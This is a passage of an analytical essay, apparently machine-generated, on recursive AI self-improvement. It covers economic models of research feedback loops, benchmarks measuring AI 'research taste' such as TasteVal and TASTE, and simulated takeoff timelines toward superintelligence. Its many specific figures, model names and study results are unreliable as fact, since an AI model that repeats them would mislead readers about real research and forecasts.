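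Cunningham and Shetty also let the robots grow taller by eating the apples they pick. In each generation, AI finds every improvement within its reach, and the total found so far determines the next generation's reach. Progress sustains itself if enough improvements lie just above the current reach. For example, if growing 1 cm lets a robot reach enough new apples to grow another 1.2 cm, growth speeds up, but if the new apples add only 0.8 cm, growth dies out.

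In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the robot can also grow taller than a person and pick apples that people can't reach, though nobody knows how many of those there are. Tadepalli's f stops at the tasks people can do, so it can't represent this extra reach. But Cunningham and Shetty assume that robots are plentiful, so they leave out the cost of running AI, which is the tighter constraint in Tadepalli's calibration. They also leave out experiment compute and the help that AI gives to human researchers.

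### Measuring the strength of the loop directly

The nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, including Cunningham, avoid having to describe tasks or ideas at all. Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into three steps and ask how large a percentage change each step produces. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

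(software progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of software progress) > 1

They estimate the first factor, r, at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. With r at 1, progress would accelerate only if those 15 points raised research effort at least tenfold, or about 15% per point.

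Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the second factor, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to programmers was close to zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Even if that figure is right, which they doubt, the gain is only 9% per point. In the notation used here, θ × r is about 0.56, a little over half the value needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

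An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the rate. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, for example, the current rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Later evidence supports that caution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that gains in capability add quality-adjusted research labour much faster than he had thought, though he still considered it plausible that a compute shortage would slow progress later. METR's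 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

If smarter AI speeds up research by making better decisions, a direct measurement of the loop includes that gain in the second factor. But the measurement can't separate better judgement from faster coding, and it covers only the AI systems that laboratories have already used. It isn't evidence that returns will be the same above the human level.

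Cunningham and colleagues also propose an indirect method, which does need an assumption about quality. They multiply the number of AI copies by e^(γI), where I is the index score and γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3, so each extra point is equivalent to having between 16% and 35% more copies. A doubling of effective compute is then equivalent to between one and two doublings of the number of copies, close to the exchange rates that Davidson considered. The method also brings back the assumption that Tadepalli wanted to avoid, since enough weak AIs can always match a strong one.

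Under this method, the effect on research also depends on the share of its research budget that a laboratory spends on running AI. That share has to exceed about half for progress to sustain itself if γ is 0.3, and even the whole budget would not be quite enough if γ is 0.15. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the share, but it is probably still small and rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

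The paper's closest equivalent to Tadepalli's distinction is in an appendix, which treats the efficiency of training AI and the efficiency of running it as separate stocks of knowledge. Better AI improves both, and each has its own feedback loop. In the appendix, the effects of the two loops add up, so a strong loop can compensate for a weak one, whereas in Tadepalli's model the weaker of the two sets the limit.

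The results differ partly because they describe different periods. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether progress is accelerating now, given how useful each input is today. Tadepalli calculates what happens in the long run, when the scarcer input has become the bottleneck. A laboratory's progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow as that bottleneck takes effect.

Such a burst could also come from uneven abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that improves only some of the algorithms a laboratory depends on. If a model's total cost is the sum of two processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, and think it may lag at developing qualities like "taste". The paper has no variable for research taste and lists modelling it as future work.

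## Measuring the research judgement of AI systems (2025 to 2026)

The AI Futures Project inferred its first values for the taste exponent, m, from surveys and from AI's progress in other skills, because nobody had measured research taste directly. Estimating m from data requires a scale on which one AI can have twice the taste of another.

The AI Futures Model's equations suggest a scale for research taste, since a researcher with twice the taste should reach the same result with half the experimenting. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an informal online argument for taste-driven acceleration, uses a similar definition and considers the extreme case, in which a researcher has enough taste to work out the next design from experiments that others have already run. A useful test would therefore measure how much research output an AI gets from a given amount of compute, with coding skill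 held fixed. Otherwise an AI that wrote better code would appear to have better judgement, and a growth model with separate terms for coding and taste would count that gain twice.

### Giving every researcher the same programmer

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests an AI's research judgement by having it act as the Researcher. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the results and decides what to try next, but it cannot write or run experiment code. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, acts as the Coder in every run and isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. AI monitors reject instructions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder. They also reject reports in which the Coder suggests what to do next.

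Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that AI developers cannot train on them, but they published one that they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error at predicting good text, with every language weighted equally. The Researcher has to decide how to filter out spam and how often to repeat the Zulu text, since the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu compared with 1.47 billion of Chinese. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 AI chip and up to 120 hours of clock time.

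For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same budgets with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the literature before starting. They had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reached in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. If the AI finished with a score that the expert had passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 0.25. This comparison doesn't work when an AI is much better or worse than the expert, so Jaffe and Sherburn added GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5 as reference points. They compared each model with the reference released closest to it and converted the result into expert units.

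Experiments run one at a time on the same chip, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. Doubling research taste has the same effect in the AI Futures Model, so the result is easy to use there. Doubling the number of chips would help less, because a researcher has to see some results before choosing the next experiment.

### A faster route to a similar result

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. These are some of the results:

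| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% range | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% range 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model. The ranges are wide mostly because results vary widely between tasks, and an unusual task tends to shift all the models together. When they changed the reference points or left out the newest models, the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

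The comparison is demanding in one respect, since it compares an AI's average run with the best human attempt. It also doesn't account for cost. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, so a company could buy about 32 AI runs for the price of one expert run. But the experts were not necessarily as good as the best researcher at a leading company, so a multiplier above 1 doesn't show that AI has reached the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

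The final scores rose much less sharply than the compute multiplier. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in December 2025. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose only 13%, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the multiplier fourfold.

Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. Late in a run, an expert needs many hours for each small gain, so an AI that finishes slightly ahead has saved a lot of compute. Steady gains in final score would turn into larger and larger savings as models reached the flat part of the expert's curve. Part of the acceleration may come from this effect rather than from judgement improving faster. Jaffe and Sherburn's check with smaller budgets fits this explanation, because the doubling time lengthens when they cut runs short. With at least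 10 hours of computing, however, it stays within the original range. The savings are real in either case, but a trend that depends on the shape of eight curves may not carry over to research in which the curve flattens earlier or later.

Several smaller experiments tested what the multiplier reflects. Letting Opus 4.8 do its own coding gave a multiplier of 0.80 instead of 0.84, so the division of labour probably doesn't hide much ability. Making Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran improved its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 (range 0.86 to 2.18) and raised the total cost by 53%. The model began writing down numerical predictions and setting conditions for stopping an experiment early. This is weak evidence against the view that taste improves only with new experimental results.

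Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until late 2030. This suggests that some of the skills behind taste are improving much more slowly than the headline figure.

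None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The strongest submissions mostly combined published methods. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. The tasks seem to reward skilful use of known ideas, so the trend is weak evidence about whether AI could come up with a method like Muon, the standout human contribution in the NanoGPT contest.

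### Agreement with experts

Most other tests compare an AI's judgements with people's. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The AI has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

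The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The other models' scores were no better than guessing, given a margin of error of about ten points. These models include Claude Opus 5, whose multiplier on TasteVal is above 1.

When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although the instructions warned against this. This bias explains part of the gap. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

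The human standard is also not very reliable. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the figure of 77% applies to unusually clear cases. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, and a reader in the discussion of *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about questions that only experiments can settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. An AI with more accurate expectations than the raters would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

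The same problem affects *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), which tested eight models on choosing the next step for a research project. The models often showed a consistent preference for directions that the original researchers had not recommended. The test cannot determine whether this reflects poor taste or better taste than the researchers had.

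### What a field goes on to value

Judging research ideas by the citations they later receive avoids relying on a few raters. In December 2025, Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published *TastyBench*, which tests whether models can tell which of 38 papers on training language models gained citations fastest. The models saw a summary of each paper's idea without its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, but Mahajan and the co-authors had no human results for comparison. They also doubted that citations are a good measure, because citations may depend on an author's fame or access to compute, and because published papers mostly describe ideas that worked.

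In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) found much better performance. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. These comparisons were easier than TastyBench's because the papers in each pair differed substantially in citations and the models saw titles and abstracts, which often mention results. A laboratory choosing its next experiment usually has to compare several similar ideas before it has any results, which is closer to TastyBench's task.

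Training on a field's past publication decisions can teach a model to predict them better than experts do. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had models predict which of four journal tiers had published a research idea. In management research, a small model trained on publication records was right 59.2% of the time. A majority vote of journal editors and board members scored 41.6%, and leading models without this training averaged 31.1%, against 25% for guessing. Low scores on tests of agreement may therefore be partly due to a lack of training for them. But predicting which ideas a field rewards is different from finding ideas that speed up research.

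In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models generate research ideas. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. They reported that models found the general directions a field was working on more easily than the concrete approaches it went on to use. This weakness is plausible, but researchers pursue only some of the good ideas available, so a proposal that matches no paper might still have worked.

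### Judging the next step in hindsight

Anthropic compared models with its own researchers at 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, won 64%.

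The improvement is informative, but the win rates themselves are not, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher's choice is weak and 20% when it is strong, it would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their choices were weak. An AI judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

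*rTaste* (2026) tested models on proposing small experiments that needed few resources, before anyone knew the outcome. About three in five of the proposals from four larger models met its standard, compared with about one in five from two smaller models. Three language models audited the results, so this test also depends on AI judgement. Neither comparison measures how much compute a better choice saves, which a growth model needs as an input.

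### Why the tests disagree

Opus 5 can beat experts on TasteVal yet do no better than guessing on TASTE partly because only TasteVal lets it experiment. It runs about 22 experiments on TasteVal and sees a score after most of them, so it can recover from a bad idea. On TASTE it judges a written plan once.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data from the models on four tasks to measure how much a clear score helps. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the scores, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who lacked them. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that taste improves more slowly without a clear score, but two models are too few to be sure.

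The tests also cover different decisions. TastyBench distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to do it. TasteVal measures tactical taste, while TASTE and the citation tests are closer to strategic taste. AI may be much better at tactical taste, which developers can train by rewarding successful experiments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

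### From TasteVal to the taste exponent

TasteVal's trend can be converted into m by dividing two growth rates. Taste that doubles every three months doubles four times a year. Suppose software efficiency grows fivefold a year, the starting rate in METR's simpler model, and training compute grows 2.6-fold. Effective compute then grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, which is about 3.7 doublings, so

m = 4 / 3.7 ≈ 1.1

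This is well above the AI Futures Model's threshold for taste-only acceleration, which is 0.315 in the median case. At this rate of growth in effective compute, taste has to double at least every ten months or so to reach the threshold. The next table applies the same calculation to other estimates from TasteVal:

| Trend | Doubling time | m | Length of each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
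|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier since December 2025, fast end of range | 1.7 months | 1.9 | 56% |
| Central estimate | 3.0 months | 1.1 | 61% |
| Slow end of range | 5.0 months | 0.65 | 70% |
| Compute multiplier before December 2025 | 14.0 months | 0.23 | 128% |
| Final score, whole period | 14.6 months | 0.22 | 134% |

Whether m exceeds the threshold depends on the choice of trend, not on the statistical uncertainty in the recent one. The older trend gives nearly the same value as the AI Futures Project's original median of 0.248. The final score is a poorer match for taste in the equations, because it doesn't measure how quickly research proceeds. Even so, a reader who thinks the compute multiplier exaggerates recent gains has a reason to choose a value well below 1.

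A second conversion does not assume how fast effective compute grows. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so m is again about 1. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that under Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters the multiplier would double about every 8 points, so taste is improving about 1.7 times as fast as he assumed. Multiplying his m of about 0.38 by 1.7 gives only about 0.65. The two estimates of m differ because they imply different numbers of index points per doubling of effective compute, and that number is uncertain.

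Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the calculation in which Cunningham and colleagues had found the whole feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. Better experimental taste makes experiment compute about 15% more productive per index point. If AI did all the research, progress would then sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues considered for the value of smarter AI. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

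All of these conversions assume that effective compute caused the improvement and that the relationship will continue. The evidence for the faster rate covers less than a year and eight tasks. The equation also treats m as constant, which is hard to reconcile with a jump from 0.23 to about 1.1 in December 2025. If developers had found a better way to train models on experiments with clear scores, taste would rise quickly for a while, but each further doubling of effective compute would not add as much. Frontier research also runs on many thousands of chips in parallel, where a misjudged experiment uses far more compute than a few hours on one H100.

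The largest omission is the choice of problem, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem for every participant. AI companies still mostly leave that choice to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's staff set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents write. Share of text is a weak measure, because an important decision may take one sentence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's description of who makes the decisions.

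Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve as fast as the part they did. Suppose instead that taste is the geometric mean of skill at choosing problems and skill at designing experiments, and that AI improves only at designing experiments. Then m would fall by half, from about 1.1 to 0.54, which is still above 0.315. But one skill may not make up for the other so easily. If efficient experiments on an unimportant problem are worth almost nothing, m depends mainly on how fast AI gets better at choosing problems, which no test has yet measured in units of compute.

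## How much a quality term changes the predicted dates

Estimates of the taste exponent, m, range from about 0.2 to almost 2, and a model that omits quality effectively sets m to zero. A short calculation converts these values into years.

### From the taste exponent to a number of years

With research fully automated, and with training compute and experiment throughput fixed, the AI Futures Model's equation for software progress is:

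growth rate of S = constant × S^(m−β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(m−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before. Call this ratio q. If the first doubling takes D months, ten doublings take

D × (1 + q + q^2 + … + q^9) = D × (1 − q^10)/(1 − q)

Ten doublings improve S about 1,000-fold. On one measure, that is slightly more than all the progress of the past seven years: Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With D at 4.5 months and β at 0.5, the results are:

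| m | Length of each doubling of S, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141% | 8.5 years | 28 years |
| 0.34 | 112% | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| 0.60 | 93% | 2.4 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 71% | 6 days | 1.2 years |

The two middle values of m come from Davidson's estimates of how much research speeds up as AI gets smarter, and TasteVal's recent trend implies a value close to 1. Chan and colleagues use the 4.5-month doubling time. In METR's simpler model, S starts out growing fivefold a year, so it doubles every 5.2 months. Using that doubling time would make every total about 15% longer.

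The value of β is only illustrative. It is higher than the AI Futures Project's median of 0.315 and lower than 0.65, the middle of METR's range. If β is 0.8 and m is 0.60, each doubling takes 15% more time than the last instead of 7% less, and ten doublings take 7.6 years instead of 2.8.

These percentages look smaller than those for the AI Futures Model because they are per doubling of S, not per doubling of taste. In that model's median case, each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last. Taste doubles once for every four doublings of S, so each doubling of S takes about 5% longer than the last.

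The predicted dates depend most on whether m is above or below β. Davidson's two estimates of m, 0.34 and 0.60, fall on either side of β when β is 0.5, so the forecasts diverge further with every doubling. A millionfold improvement, or twenty doublings, takes 26 years with the lower estimate and 4.2 years with the higher one.

The calculation also assumes that m and β stay constant. Ord warns that measurements over a limited range can't show whether progress will eventually explode or fizzle, because feedback could later strengthen or weaken enough to change the outcome.

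### Faster starts, more compute and more copies

The example starts at roughly today's pace of software progress, but by the time AI does all the research, its numbers and speed may already have made progress much faster. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of 4.5 months, every total in the table would be a tenth as long. With m at zero, ten doublings would then take 2.8 years, the same as with m at 0.60 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Twenty doublings would still take 93 years, because each doubling takes longer than the last.

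Ord points out that research running steadily at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year, which would bring many of the same dangers as an explosion even without any acceleration.

The example also keeps compute fixed. Suppose instead that training compute doubles every year while experiment compute stays the same. Each new AI then has better taste than software progress alone would give it. Ten doublings of S take 3.9 years instead of 6.5 with m at 0.34, and 1.9 years instead of 2.8 with m at 0.60. With m at zero nothing changes, because bigger training runs don't improve the AI's choices. More experiment compute would speed up progress in every case.

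Finally, better software lets a laboratory run more copies of its AI, which can write and check more code. If this made throughput grow as S^0.2, its exponent would add to m, so an m of 0.34 would have the same effect as an m of 0.54 without it. Progress would then accelerate, although neither effect is strong enough to cause this alone. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues qualitatively that gains in taste combine with gains in speed, numbers and coordination, and that together they might cross the threshold.

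Ryan Greenblatt replied that adding taste to the other ways of using better software might make AI research labour grow as S^1.3 instead of in proportion to S. One reason is that a laboratory with several ways to improve exhausts each more slowly. He thought developers could train taste by having AI predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than any person could learn from, but he had no firm view on the size of the benefit.

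### Before and after full automation

Takeoff forecasts usually give at least two dates, one for when AI takes over the work and one for when it becomes far better than people. A quality term affects the two dates very differently.

While people still choose the experiments, an AI with worse judgement about experiments than theirs can speed up the coding, but improving its taste from poor to mediocre changes little because nobody acts on its choices. In the AI Futures Model, AI with the taste of a median researcher raises a laboratory's average taste by 12%. If full automation of coding is two years away at the present pace and software accounts for half of AI progress, having AI with that much taste throughout the two years would make overall progress about 6% faster and bring automation six weeks earlier. The gain is smaller if the laboratory's best people already make the important choices.

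Kokotajlo expected roughly this order of events. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he checked his own settings and found that AI matched the median researcher's taste in May 2030, by which time it was multiplying effective coding labour about tenfold. If this is about right, as it seemed to him, leaving out a quality term makes forecasts of when AI automates coding only slightly less accurate. Most of those forecasts give dates around 2030.

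The argument fails if AI's judgement becomes better than that of the people in charge before coding is fully automated. In the same example, an AI two standard deviations above the median researcher would make the laboratory's taste 2.1 times as good. Overall progress would be about 55% faster, and automation would arrive eight or nine months early instead of six weeks early.

This could already be starting to happen. On TasteVal's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 gets more from its compute than the best expert. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into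 one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through. A company that noticed these habits might keep people in charge for longer, and the AI's better choices can't speed up research until the company acts on them.

The exponent m matters much more once AI does all the coding but people still have better judgement. If AI's taste is then at the median researcher's level, it has to improve 3.7-fold to match the best researcher's. With m at 0.25, this takes about seven and a half doublings of effective compute, or two years at the 2026 pace. With m at 1, it takes fewer than two doublings, or about six months.

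After that, AI makes all the choices and the calculation at the start of this section applies. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the overall effect by putting TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates for everything else. They ran 10,000 simulations:

| | With Kokotajlo's estimate of taste | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with taste-only acceleration | 51% | 88% |
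| Simulations with superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The median moves by only about a year and a half, partly because Kokotajlo already expected taste to improve quickly and partly because compute keeps growing in the simulations. A forecaster who started with m near zero would have to move the date much further.

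In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, an earlier start tended to go with a faster takeoff. Of the simulations in which AI matched the best human coders in 2027, 35% accelerated more strongly than the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. One reason is that the forecasters assumed coding and taste tend to improve together. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that an early start should go with a fast takeoff, because a later takeoff would begin with far more compute.

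### The time it takes to train a successor

The equation leaves out the training delay that the AI Futures Project added to its model in August 2026. With m at 1, the omission leads to absurd results. The tenth doubling of S takes six days, the twentieth takes less than five hours, and S reaches infinity after 15 months.

Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, replaces the continuous equation with a series of steps. In each step an AI builds a better successor, and the time this takes is the generation time. If the generation time is never less than three months, there are at most four generations a year. Each produces a finite improvement, so S is finite at every date, whatever the values of m and β.

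S can reach infinity only if generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord cites a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after six months, and so on, and all the doublings together never take more than four years. But if the generations last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and S stays finite at every date however much each generation improves on the last.

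Progress can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that if an AI's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and would be finite at every date. A forecaster who saw only the first three months might conclude that capability was about to become infinite. Ord considers this kind of growth much more likely than growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

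A fixed training time can be added to the worked example. Suppose that training takes three months and uses the methods known when it began. The finished AI then chooses all the experiments for the next three months, while its successor trains. With β at 0.5 and the same starting pace as before, ten doublings of S take:

| m | AI benefits immediately | Training takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 years | 28 years |
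| 0.34 | 6.5 years | 7.3 years |
| 0.60 | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 1.2 years | 2.6 years |

The training delay adds 13% to the total when m is 0.34, but more than doubles it when m is 1. If training took one month, the total for m = 1 would be 1.8 years. Long training runs therefore narrow the gap between forecasts with moderate and high values of m, but don't change which forecasts accelerate.

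Laboratories could also use better software to shorten training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a laboratory that uses one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. In the paper's median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Faster training requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the notation used here, the original number of doublings is 1/(m−β). With β at 0.5, the extra doubling raises the total from 10 to 11 if m is 0.60, and from 2 to 3 if m is 1, so the delay is again proportionally largest in the fastest scenarios.

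This estimate assumes that laboratories have been shortening their training runs. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which the first AI to automate research has just taken 100 days to train. The laboratory then divides its compute equally between research and continuous retraining. Retraining roughly triples the time the explosion takes to reach infinity in the equations, from 5 months to 16. If the initial run takes 30 days, retraining only about doubles the time. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have become much shorter by then, or laboratories can make large improvements without retraining, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run the same model.

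Some feedback loops are already very short. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, whereas designing better pretraining takes months and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same, so he thinks the generation time probably has a minimum.

Growth may settle into a new exponential once generations are as short as they can be. If each generation takes a year and makes AI four times as capable, capability grows fourfold a year. If AI shortens generations to a minimum of three months, growth rises to 256-fold a year and stays there. Progress accelerates only while generations are getting shorter. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which forecasters now have to guess.

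### How far software and taste can improve

Even with no delay for training, S can't improve forever. Forethought's lowest estimate of the limit is six orders of magnitude. The ten doublings in the worked example cover only three, so the example ends well before the limit.

The limit can still slow progress before S reaches it. If m is 0.60, the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, and returns fall according to Davidson and Houlden's rule, progress stops accelerating after about six doublings. The first ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times more efficient, take 3.1 years instead of 2.8. The first twenty, which make it about a million times more efficient, take 9.1 years instead of 4.2.

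Ord lists several other ceilings that could stop an explosion early. Neural networks may be far less efficient than the best possible design, and researchers may not find a way to move beyond them. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people rarely put into words.

A ceiling on taste could matter sooner than a ceiling on S. Over ten doublings of S, taste improves 11-fold if m is 0.34, 64-fold if m is 0.60 and about 1,000-fold if m is 1. Like *AI 2027*, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that taste has plenty of room to improve. Its rough guess is that the best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although the two groups have almost the same brains, genes and experience. This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling just above the best human, but it doesn't show that a 1,000-fold improvement is possible.

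Suppose m is 1 but taste can't improve more than 50-fold. Once taste reaches that ceiling, each doubling of S takes 41% longer than the last, as if m were zero. The first ten doublings take 1.7 years, compared with 1.2 years if taste could keep improving. The first twenty take 27 years instead of 15 months.
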